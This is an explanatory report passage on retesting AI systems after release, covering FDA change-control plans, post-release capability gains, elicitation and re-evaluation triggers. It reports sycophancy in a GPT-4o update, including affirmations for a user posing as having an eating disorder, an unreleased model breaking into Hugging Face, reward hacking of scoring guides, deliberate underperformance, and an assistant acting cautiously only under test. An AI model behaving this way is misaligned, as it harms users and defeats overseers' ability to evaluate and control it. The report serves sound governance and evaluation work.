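The directive is due for revision. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that it was last updated in January 2023. On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new version. The update was still pending in July, and the 2023 text appears to be the latest the department has published.

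The memorandum also orders a yearly review of the directive to keep up with AI. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. A yearly review can address outdated requirements, which retesting against them cannot do. But the memorandum leaves open whether a stricter directive would apply to weapons the department has already approved. If not, a fielded weapon could keep its 2023 baseline through many annual revisions, as the 737 kept rules from 1967.

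The White House also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system on which US forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. Lockheed Martin cannot alter a parked F-35 from its headquarters, but a company that hosts an AI model on its own servers can replace it overnight. The forces would not know to retest the model unless they learned of the change.

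## Approving future changes in advance for AI medical devices

An aircraft manufacturer designs a change and then works out with the authority how much of the old approval the change reopens. In the United States, makers of medical devices can settle that question before they develop the change. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the original product. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make and the tests each must pass. The manufacturer can then make those changes, if they pass, without asking the FDA again.

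Without a change plan approved in advance, a manufacturer generally needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. An AI device may therefore need one each time the manufacturer retrains the model on new patient data. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after authorisation, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, and manufacturers generally lock the model once it is on the market.

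The FDA first described these plans in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law for all kinds of devices in December 2022. The FDA published its guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. Its August 2025 version keeps the same three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. FDA staff stressed in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that plans are optional. But a manufacturer that uses an authorised plan must follow it.

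### The three parts of a plan

The description lists each planned change and the performance the device should reach after it. It also states whether software or a person will install the update, whether every device will get the same version, and how often updates will come. The FDA recommends listing only a few specific changes. Suitable changes include improving measured performance through retraining, supporting another make of scanner, and adapting the device to a group of patients within the population it already serves. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

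The protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. It also sets the passing scores before the update is tested. The manufacturer has to keep its test data away from the developers. If developers test ten versions on the same data and release the best one, its score will partly reflect luck. The FDA therefore asks how the manufacturer will prevent developers from learning too much about a test set they use repeatedly.

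The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the latest one. Suppose a plan lets each update miss up to 2 percentage points more cases than the version before it. Five updates could then lose 10 points, whereas testing against the original would limit the total loss to 2. Aviation authorities want a fixed reference design for the same reason. The law also requires a competitor that seeks clearance by comparing its product with an existing device to use the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan.

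The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. It should also cover the device's other software and its hardware. The FDA therefore asks for the kind of combined assessment that Boeing never made for the 737 MAX, and asks for it before the first change.

### Changes outside the plan and failed tests

Before releasing an update, the manufacturer has to check that the plan lists the change and that the protocol was followed and its acceptance criteria met. If so, it records the change and releases the update. If the plan does not list the change, the ordinary rules apply, though a minor change may still not need a submission.

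A change listed in the plan will probably still need a new submission if the manufacturer doesn't make it the way the plan describes. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company's plan covers retraining software that recommends ventilator settings. The company needs a new submission because it has to use a different reference standard, which is the method for deciding the correct answer in each case. Passing the plan's tests would mean little if the manufacturer could change how it decides which answers are correct.

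When an update fails its tests, the manufacturer should record the failure and not implement the change. It may test again if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable if, for example, a test computer broke. But the manufacturer conducts the investigation itself, and the FDA does not intend to re-review changes made under an authorised plan, so much depends on the company's own quality system.

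A manufacturer that wants to relax a pass mark after a bad result normally needs to make a new submission, because the pass mark is part of the plan. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seek a court order or seize the product.

### Retraining a patient monitor

Another example in the guidance's appendix is intensive-care software that reads signals such as heart activity, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The authorised plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The retrained model must have a significantly lower false-alarm rate, and its sensitivity, the share of real episodes that it detects, must stay within a set margin of the original figure.

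The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original software detects 90 per cent of episodes and the margin is 2 percentage points. The retrained version detects 89.5 per cent in the test data. With 1,000 episodes, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 87.6 to 91.4 per cent, so the update fails because the true figure could be below 88 per cent. With 4,000 episodes, the interval narrows to between 88.6 and 90.4 per cent, and the update passes, provided that false alarms have fallen. The same detection rate can pass or fail depending on how much test data the manufacturer collects, which is a good reason to fix the statistical method in advance.

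In the FDA's second scenario, the manufacturer retrains the model under the same protocol. Sensitivity and false alarms stay the same, but the new model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability but needs a new submission to do so, because the plan has no method for testing predictions and the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

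The manufacturer didn't intend to add this ability and noticed it while testing for something else. It could easily have missed the change, since both planned measurements had stayed the same. The example also leaves open what should happen if the manufacturer releases the model without advertising the prediction. Alarms might then sound earlier than nurses expect, and nurses who find nothing wrong with the patient might start to ignore the alarms.

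### How many devices have plans

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, searched FDA databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of the 794 they found, 43 (5.4 per cent) had predetermined change control plans, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The FDA authorised the first device with a plan in the third quarter of 2023.

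The researchers also found that manufacturers had disclosed a list of modifications for 90 per cent of the plans, a protocol for 83 per cent, arrangements for notifying users for 74 per cent and an impact assessment for 72 per cent. These figures measure public reporting, so a missing item may still be in the confidential plan. Among the devices with notification arrangements, 70 per cent relied at least partly on changes to the labelling or instructions, which a nurse who never rereads them could easily miss. Only 33 per cent used a message in the device's interface.

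*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher figure, with plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024, or 16.7 per cent. If both studies were right and covered the same devices, there would be only 15 plans in the rest of the three-year period. The samples probably differ, since the larger study averages 265 devices a year. The safer conclusion is that most new AI devices have no plan, although the exact percentage is uncertain.

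Of the 28 plans, 15 were for radiology devices. This is unsurprising, because developers can run a new version on stored scans and compare its output with established diagnoses.

Neither count shows how often manufacturers have used their plans, or whether patients benefited. But at least one company has used its plan for a substantial update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a new version of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the original's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). The developers also had to show that it was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. They kept each patient's data in a single dataset, so the model could not score well by recognising people from its training.

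Dabek and colleagues called the low use of plans a possible missed opportunity and said the barriers had not been identified. Companies with different levels of experience had obtained plans, so unfamiliarity with the FDA is probably not the whole explanation. One likely barrier is that manufacturers must predict their changes. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses an EU proposal to add similar plans to its device law, notes that developers of innovative AI often cannot do this when they apply. Plans also take work to write. If the FDA and the manufacturer cannot resolve a plan's faults, the FDA may authorise the device only without it.

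### Why the method suits narrow changes

The patient monitor has a stated use, so the manufacturer knows which patients and conditions to include in its tests. It can summarize the monitor's performance in a few numbers with agreed limits, and collect past cases in which clinicians know what happened to the patient. This lets the FDA judge a test before the update exists. Boeing could not have written such a plan for extending MCAS to low speeds, because it did not learn until flight tests that the aircraft needed the extension.

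Setting the test in advance also fixes part of the requirements baseline. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will replace old test data to reflect current patients and the current standard of care, but the pass marks can still become outdated. If doctors found a treatment that worked only in the first minutes of an emergency, a monitor could keep meeting its original targets and still sound the alarm too late for the treatment to work. Someone would have to revise the plan, and the manufacturer would have little reason to propose this if every update was passing.

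Approving changes in advance works less well for software that learns continuously, although the FDA will consider plans that let software install changes automatically. The FDA suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on those changes. A manual update gives an engineer a chance to notice an unexpected ability, such as the monitor's predictions, before patients depend on the new version.

### What a plan for a general-purpose model could specify

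The FDA has begun to consider devices built on general-purpose models. In August 2026 it asked for views in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which proposes no new policy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that these devices accept open-ended questions and can change when someone edits a prompt, a safeguard or the way the software looks up information. The company that supplies the underlying model can also change that model.

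The FDA is considering an approach based on how the medical profession assesses doctors. The manufacturer would test a range of competencies and then confirm the results with clinical evidence. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA authorisation, lists ten areas for testing, including recognising emergencies, calculating doses and staying within the device's permitted scope. The tests would cover the finished device rather than the model alone. After a modification, the manufacturer could retest the same competencies, possibly under a predetermined plan.

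Approving changes in advance could work for a device that answers questions about diabetes, because the FDA would still know what the device was for. A general-purpose model on its own has no such specific purpose. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that general-purpose systems usually lack an initial assessment that defines an intended purpose, so there is no baseline to compare a change against.

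A developer could still write a partial plan. The plan could allow retraining on more data of the same kind, a faster version, or support for another language, but exclude new tools and permission to act without human review. It could set minimum scores for useful tasks and maximum scores for dangerous ones. Most medical plans guard against a device getting worse. A plan for a general-purpose model would also have to limit improvement at dangerous tasks, because the same retraining might make the model better at both writing software and attacking it.

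When a plan has many tests, an acceptable update is likely to fail some of them by chance. With 200 tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing an acceptable update, such an update would fail ten on average. The developer would therefore need a rule, written beforehand, for which failures block the release. The tests would still miss any ability that nobody thought to list.

Reference answers are also harder to obtain. A patient's question may have many good replies, so developers increasingly use another language model to judge the replies. The FDA's guidance on change plans sets no validation thresholds for such judges, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026). The paper also cites evidence that models trained on medical scoring guides learn to exploit them, and that judges from different model families can share errors. If developers use a judge's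 scores to choose an update, that judge's scores are poor evidence that the update is safe. The paper proposes that manufacturers also document an independent clinical evaluation, which is sensible but would make frequent updates more expensive.

A device manufacturer's plan cannot bind its model supplier either. The FDA has asked how manufacturers should detect a supplier's changes, and whether suppliers might file confidential information about their models for manufacturers to cite. Innolitics reports that this information could include a commitment to announce updates, and that the FDA recognises suppliers have limited incentive to disclose. Until suppliers make such commitments, a manufacturer would do better contracting for a fixed version of the model. For now, a predetermined plan looks more useful for a product with a defined use than for the general-purpose model inside it.

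### When one hospital system feeds another

Even a narrow device with a good plan can cause problems for other systems that rely on it. Schnurr, writing for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, gives a hypothetical example of a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses. System C monitors patients on the ward after surgery, with a more sensitive alarm for those System A rated high-risk. System D uses System C's predictions to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

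The vendor of System A then retrains its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, under a plan it declared in advance. The new version is more accurate for elderly people and passes its tests. Under the EU's AI Act, the original assessment probably already covers the change.

Suppose the old version of System A estimated an elderly patient's risk of serious complications at 12 per cent, and the new version estimates it at 8 per cent. If the high-risk group begins at 10 per cent, the patient is no longer in it, and System C now sounds the alarm only after a larger change in vital signs. The new estimate may be more accurate, but the vendor of System C chose and tested its alarm settings with the old estimates, which may have given elderly patients extra protection by overstating their risk. System C could therefore become less safe without any change to its own software, and System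 D would pass the effect on to decisions about beds. An engineer who examined only the modified part would miss the danger, as with the angle-of-attack sensor on the 737 MAX.

In its guidance, the FDA partly addresses this problem by asking manufacturers whether they need to test a modified device with other equipment that uses its output. But System A's vendor may not know what each hospital has connected to it, and System C's vendor may not hear about the update in time. The hospital knows about the connections but may lack the data and staff to test them.

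One remedy would be for System A's vendor to run the old and new versions on the same patients and give the hospital both sets of scores before the update. The hospital could then see how many patients would change risk group and ask System C's vendor whether its settings still work. The FDA already suggests that manufacturers consider rerunning past patient data, letting users decline an update and providing a way to return to the previous version. These options matter more for connected systems because the hospital may need to keep the old version of System A until the other vendors finish testing.

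## How AI systems gain capability after release

In the hospital example, System A's vendor at least knew it had retrained its model. A general-purpose AI model can become more capable even if its developer does nothing, because customers connect it to tools, write better instructions or pay for it to work longer. A post-release enhancement is anything that makes a released system more capable.

### Who controls each route

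Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a small, selected set of examples. Agent software is a program that lets a model take a series of actions, such as running code, and feeds the results back to the model.

| Route | Who controls it | Do the weights change? | Would the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | The developer | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning by others | Customers, or anyone with a copy of the weights | Yes, in the tuned copy | Only if it happens on the developer's servers |
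| Tools and agent software | The developer, other companies or users | No | Partly, from the requests the model receives |
| Better prompting | Anyone who uses the model | No | Yes, if it hosts the model and examines its logs |
| More computing time per answer | Whoever pays, within any limits the host sets | No | Yes, if it hosts the model |
| Memory of earlier conversations | The developer, or a company that builds on the model | No | Yes, if it stores the memories |
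| Learning during use | Whoever runs the learning system | Yes, repeatedly | It could log the updates without knowing what they had taught the model |

How much the developer can see depends mostly on who runs the model. When customers reach it over the internet, every prompt passes through the host's computers. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can fine-tune a copy on their own machines, and the developer won't know unless that person publishes the result. The same is true of someone who steals the weights.

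A regulator can follow public releases of models and agent software, but it generally learns about private retraining, prompts, memories and computing budgets only if a company reports them or gives it access. Even the public releases are hard to keep up with. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a finding that new versions of popular agent programs come out more than twice a day.

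### Gains measured in training compute

Enhancements are hard to compare because a gain of 5 points may mean much more on one test than on another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It relies on the tendency of models to perform better when developers use more computation to train them. Suppose a developer trains a model with compute C and then adds an enhancement. Researchers measure the enhanced model's performance and estimate C′, the training compute needed to match that performance without the enhancement. The gain is C′ ÷ C.

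Toolformer, for example, is a small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. On those tests, learning to use tools therefore helped as much as increasing the model's training compute more than 20-fold would have. The fine-tuning used only about 0.1 per cent as much compute as the original training.

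Most of the enhancements in the review had gains above 5. Asking a model to reason step by step had a gain of more than 9 on many tests without further training, but made each answer about ten times as expensive. Using a second model to pick the best of 100 solutions had a gain of more than 26 on a mathematics test and multiplied the cost per answer by 200. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. For GPT-4, whose training compute cost an estimated $50 million, that would be less than $500,000.

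The unit can make a gain look more general than it is. A small model with a calculator may match a much larger one at arithmetic and still be worse at everything else. Davidson and colleagues also took their figures from other researchers' papers, could often calculate only a lower limit, and did not know how much several enhancements would add when combined. The models they covered are now old, but their point about access has lasted better. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), but many can afford to enhance one.

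METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared how much GPT-4 improved through OpenAI's further training and through METR's own enhancements. It used 195 tasks, such as repairing servers, writing programs and answering research questions. In a basic agent program, GPT-4 succeeded about 5 per cent of the time before OpenAI fine-tuned it, and the June 2023 version succeeded 30 per cent of the time. METR then added tools, improved the prompts and had another model choose among eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38 per cent, but this increase was not statistically significant.

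Most of the gain therefore came from the route OpenAI controlled. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the untuned model, so the first increase is probably somewhat overstated. METR could also use only the limited fine-tuning that OpenAI sold to customers, and someone with the model's weights might have achieved more.

### Retesting the same model in better agent software

Agent software made a large difference in late 2024. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used SWE-bench, a test in which models repair faults in real software, to compare the best agents available with the best models in a basic program. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best agents' average success rate was almost 40 per cent higher. The two sides did not always use the same model, so this was not a strict retest. The report's most recent results, from 2025, showed the gap closing.

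In a stricter comparison, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in its own general-purpose agent programs and then in Claude Code and Codex, the products that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. It measured each model's time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long a task takes a human expert. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

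Neither product made a significant difference. When METR resampled its results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7 per cent of the samples and Codex in 14.5 per cent. In case Claude Code had run out of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, METR also raised its budget from 8 million tokens per task to 32 million. The preliminary result barely changed.

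Liu and Han ran seven models in three agent programs and also reran unchanged set-ups, which earlier comparisons had mostly not done. On 45 hard SWE-bench tasks, switching programs changed the outcome of 13 per cent of the tasks at the median, and rerunning the same program changed the same share. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 to 38 of the tasks whichever program it used. But with one Qwen model, on a larger set of tasks, a program called OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two, apparently because it did not continue replies that had reached the length limit. With a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than one of the others.

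Other researchers have found much larger gaps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 per cent of a smaller set of SWE-bench tasks in one agent program and 34 per cent in another. GPT-5's score fell from 46 to 12 per cent. These results are compatible with METR's if a badly suited program hides much of a strong model's ability, while an elaborate program adds little beyond what an adequate program provides. *Beyond the Model* (2026) supports the second point, finding that the advantage of complex agent software over a minimal program generally shrinks as models improve. A safety tester who uses strong models should therefore first check that the test set-up works properly, and then consider what improvements someone might invent later.

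Tools can also change what a test measures. Liu and Han at first gave the agents web access, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71 per cent of attempts. The researchers discarded those results and removed web access, which was right for measuring programming skill, but a person who wants a working attack on a computer system has no reason to remove it.

### Retesting the same model with more computing time

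The largest recent gains have come from letting models work longer. In tests of hacking skill, AISI and Irregular, a security company, found that the newest models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers typically allowed. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

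In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the effect of larger token budgets in human working time. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80 per cent chance of completing hacking tasks that take an expert about two hours. With 50 million, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. AISI also tested models on a practice network that would take an expert about 20 hours to break into completely. No model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported that the models could not do it.

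Ordinary users can afford these token budgets. In the March 2026 tests, an attempt limited to 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500 for one model. Longer tasks cost more to test, but price is a weak reason for using a small token budget when the result will support a release decision.

The gains vary greatly by subject. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, with several attempts at each task. They compared the budget that testers typically use for each benchmark, or standard test, with a much larger one:

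- On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, scores rose by an average of 11.7 percentage points, though the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.
- On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, they rose by 11.9 points.
- On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, they rose by only 0.3 points.
- On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder software test, they also rose by 0.3 points, because testers already allow up to about 16 million tokens.

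AISI's July briefing reports a gain of about 25 per cent on software tests, including SWE-Bench Pro. The figures are compatible because the briefing starts from a budget of only 1 million tokens. A measured gain depends as much on how the system was first tested as on the enhancement.

In half of these runs, the researchers also told the model whether each answer was correct and let it try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. A hacker gets similar feedback, since an attack works or fails within seconds. Someone trying to grow a virus may wait days to learn whether a step has worked, so the gains in hacking may not apply to biology.

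### Why failing a test does not prove inability

Developers often rely on an inability argument, in which they list the abilities that would be dangerous and present evidence that the model has none of them. The illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues includes an argument of this kind.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes two common ways to collect evidence about a model's safety. The developer can show that a new model scores lower on capability tests than an older one already judged safe. Or it can test for a skill that experts consider a bottleneck, such as the laboratory skill a novice would need to make a biological weapon.

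Post-release enhancements can undermine the results of tests done before release. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing time than older ones, so two models that score the same on a small budget may score very differently on a large one. Tools can also let a model do things it couldn't do alone. Davidson and colleagues mention a project that connected a language model to robotic equipment for making chemicals. A test of the model alone could have correctly found that it was unable to handle a flask, but that result would not have applied once the model was connected to the equipment.

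One success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure does not prove that it can't, because it might succeed in another set-up or on another attempt. If a model fails all of 50 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be almost 6 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058). At that rate, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 70 per cent chance of at least one success.

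Tests can understate a model's abilities if testers put too little effort into bringing them out, which is called elicitation. According to *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Meta used its own tests to rule out dangerous hacking abilities in a model. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5 to 100 per cent. The model still did not have dangerous abilities, but Meta's elicitation had been too poor for its tests to show this.

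Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that testers should try to establish an upper limit on what people could later get a model to do through fine-tuning or agent software. A team of experts can stand in for those people and try to make the model succeed. Their result is informative only about attackers with similar skills, time and money, and about methods that existed at the time. Testers also need an upper limit on what the model might do if it was deliberately underperforming in the test.

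METR has sometimes declined to set a limit on a model's capability. It found that OpenAI's o1-preview did no better than the best public model it had tested, but could not confidently say how capable o1-preview might become with more effort. METR made a narrower argument about the later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already judged that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create two risks, automated AI research and models that copy themselves and escape control, and it concluded that the new model was an incremental development of this kind. The model's estimated time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, within a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and METR saw no critical change in its architecture, its training incentives or what it could act on. The range is wide, but this argument is easier to maintain than a simple claim that the model cannot do something, because METR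 specified changes that would invalidate it.

Inability arguments are still useful for a model that fails badly even when experts help it, especially if its score has stopped rising with larger testing budgets. A developer can then keep a safety margin for later improvements. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the tester has found only a lower limit on what the model can do.

### The GPT-4o update

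Further training can also make a model's behaviour worse without giving it any dangerous new ability. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which it wrote. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

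OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation. During training, OpenAI rates the model's replies by several signals, such as whether they are correct and safe, and adjusts the model to produce more of the highly rated ones. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

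OpenAI had tested the update's mathematics, coding and conversation. Its safety checks had mainly covered malicious use, but also conversations about subjects such as suicide and health. A small group of ordinary users had also tried the update and seemed to like it, but this was poor evidence about flattery, since people often enjoy being flattered. None of the release tests measured flattery, technically called sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good scores and released the update.

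Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, had a whole section against sycophancy. The requirement was up to date, but OpenAI had no release test for it. Repeating the capability tests would not have revealed the sycophancy, however much computing power OpenAI used.

OpenAI was able to correct the fault quickly. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm. Restoring the previous version took about another day. An aircraft manufacturer can neither return a whole fleet to an older design overnight nor deliver a new fault to hundreds of millions of people in two days. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, so outside testers had little reason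 to look for them.

Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to let problems with personality, reliability or deception block a launch, even if measured results looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned trials with volunteers and said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. Although it is the hardest for outsiders to verify, the promise to act on testers' impressions may matter most, because a sycophancy test will not catch other problems that nobody has thought to measure.

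### Systems that learn during use

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because each version was a fixed model. A system that learns during use changes its own weights, so the model that testers examined soon no longer exists. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant that learns whenever programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

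Before release, testers find that the assistant refuses to write malicious software and knows little about exploiting security flaws. It then spends six months working with programmers, some of them security researchers, and learns more about such flaws. It also learns that agreeing usually satisfies people, because many honest users complain when it refuses a request. Both test results are now out of date, even though nobody has attacked the assistant or decided to update it. Its safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so new learning can overwrite it.

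Testing the assistant continuously would help, but it might also learn from the tests and become cautious only when a request resembles one. The Initiative's other suggestions include logging what the system has learned, separating the parts that learn from the parts that hold its safety behaviour, and retesting the system automatically once it has drifted too far from the version that testers approved. None of these methods is fully developed. For automatic retesting, someone would have to decide how to measure drift. A limit based on changes to the weights could miss a small change with a large effect, like the few values added to the 737 MAX's software, while a limit based on test scores would detect only what the tests cover.

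The Initiative distinguishes this kind of learning from memory, in which a system looks up earlier conversations and its weights stay the same. The distinction matters for repairs, because an engineer can delete a stored conversation but cannot reliably remove one lesson from a model's weights. It matters less for testing, because memory can also change how a system behaves. OpenAI found that stored memories sometimes made GPT-4o's flattery worse, although it had no evidence that they did so generally. A tester who starts with an empty memory could miss behaviour that appears only after months of conversation with the same person.

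In January 2026 the Initiative wrote that continual learning had not arrived at scale in frontier models and was still fairly distant by the standards of AI development. Developers instead collected feedback, trained a new version and released it. Suppliers have introduced continual learning in narrower products. In June 2026 Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* reported that MVTec had developed such a feature for industrial image recognition, to help models adapt when production conditions change. A factory can keep photographs of good and faulty parts and check the adapted model against them. No comparable test set covers everything a general-purpose assistant might learn from its users.

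## When developers test an AI system again

A developer cannot retest a released model every time a customer writes a better prompt, so it needs a re-evaluation trigger, meaning an event or amount of change that requires it to test the system again. AI companies set out their triggers in published safety policies, which they write and revise themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of tests among the features these policies share. The rules differ a good deal between companies and have changed quickly.

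### Five kinds of trigger

The oldest trigger for retesting is growth in training compute. Developers can measure compute during training, so they can schedule tests in advance. Policies usually count "effective compute", which adjusts for better methods. If a new technique achieves the same performance with half the compute, a training run of the same size that uses it counts double. But training compute doesn't account for tools and prompts that people add after release.

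Testing at fixed intervals covers those additions without anyone having to count them, and outsiders can easily tell when a test is late. But the interval stays the same however quickly models are improving.

A developer can also run a cheap automated test every week or on every new version, and call in experts for a full evaluation if the score jumps. This works only if the test measures the relevant behavior. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, it had no release test for flattery, so it had no score that could have shown an increase.

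Letting a model control a computer, or letting customers fine-tune it, can raise its capability in a single step. Tests at regular intervals could come too late, however short the interval, so the developer has to test before granting any new tool or form of access like these.

The last trigger is an incident, which can expose a gap that every planned test missed, but only after the damage has begun. During testing in summer 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

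### How far apart tests can be

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a certain level of effective compute. The developer sets the alarm level lower by a factor of M, the safety margin. The worst case is a model that scores just under the alarm level. It passes, and nobody examines it again until the next test.

By then its capability has grown by some factor g. It grows by a further factor d while the testers work and the company decides what to do. If the testers also failed to bring out everything the model could do, its true capability was higher than measured from the start, by a factor e. The next test is timely only if

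g × d × e ≤ M

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set numbers for two of these. The company would test after every 4-fold rise in effective compute and keep a 6-fold buffer. That left room for a combined 1.5-fold increase (6 ÷ 4) from growth during testing and missed capability. If new tools had doubled the model's effective capability without anyone noticing, the total increase would have been 8-fold (4 × 2), and the model would have passed the danger level before its next test. Anthropic also promised to test every three months, partly to catch such gains.

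Suppose, for illustration rather than as a forecast, that effective compute doubles every three months. A 4-fold rise then takes six months and a 6-fold rise about 7.8 months (3 × log₂ 6), which leaves seven or eight weeks to test the model and act on the result. If one doubling went unnoticed, the model would reach the danger level three months sooner, after about 4.8 months. That is more than a month before the compute trigger would require a test. To allow for such a miss and a month of testing, the developer would have to test a little more often than every four months.

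If the doubling time fell to six weeks, a compute trigger would adjust by itself, because the 4-fold rise would come after three months. A six-month calendar rule would let capability grow 16-fold between tests.

A developer can shrink any of the three factors. At the slower pace, a weekly early-warning test cuts the growth between tests to about 5 per cent, but it doesn't reduce missed capability if the developer runs it without the tools that customers use. Pausing training during the full evaluation stops the model from improving, but people outside the company may still find better ways to use released versions. Better elicitation reduces missed capability, but usually takes longer.

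The calculation depends on an accurate margin, but nobody can measure the danger level directly. Testers infer it from how scores have risen so far. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. In that case, the developer would have less margin than it thought.

### How the numbers disappeared

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its policy, including a review of the first year. In October 2024 it reported that its latest tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Some had also lacked basic elicitation, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the 6-fold buffer, because existing techniques could not predict it with confidence. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case.

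The three days hardly mattered, since a doubling every three months allows growth of only about 2 per cent in three days. The missing buffer was more serious, because without a known margin no one could tell whether three months was short enough.

Anthropic responded by lengthening the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush. This is reasonable in principle, since hurried testers miss more. But at the illustrative pace, the longer interval raises the growth between tests from 2-fold to 4-fold, so testers would have to uncover a 2-fold gain in capability in the extra time to offset the added growth.

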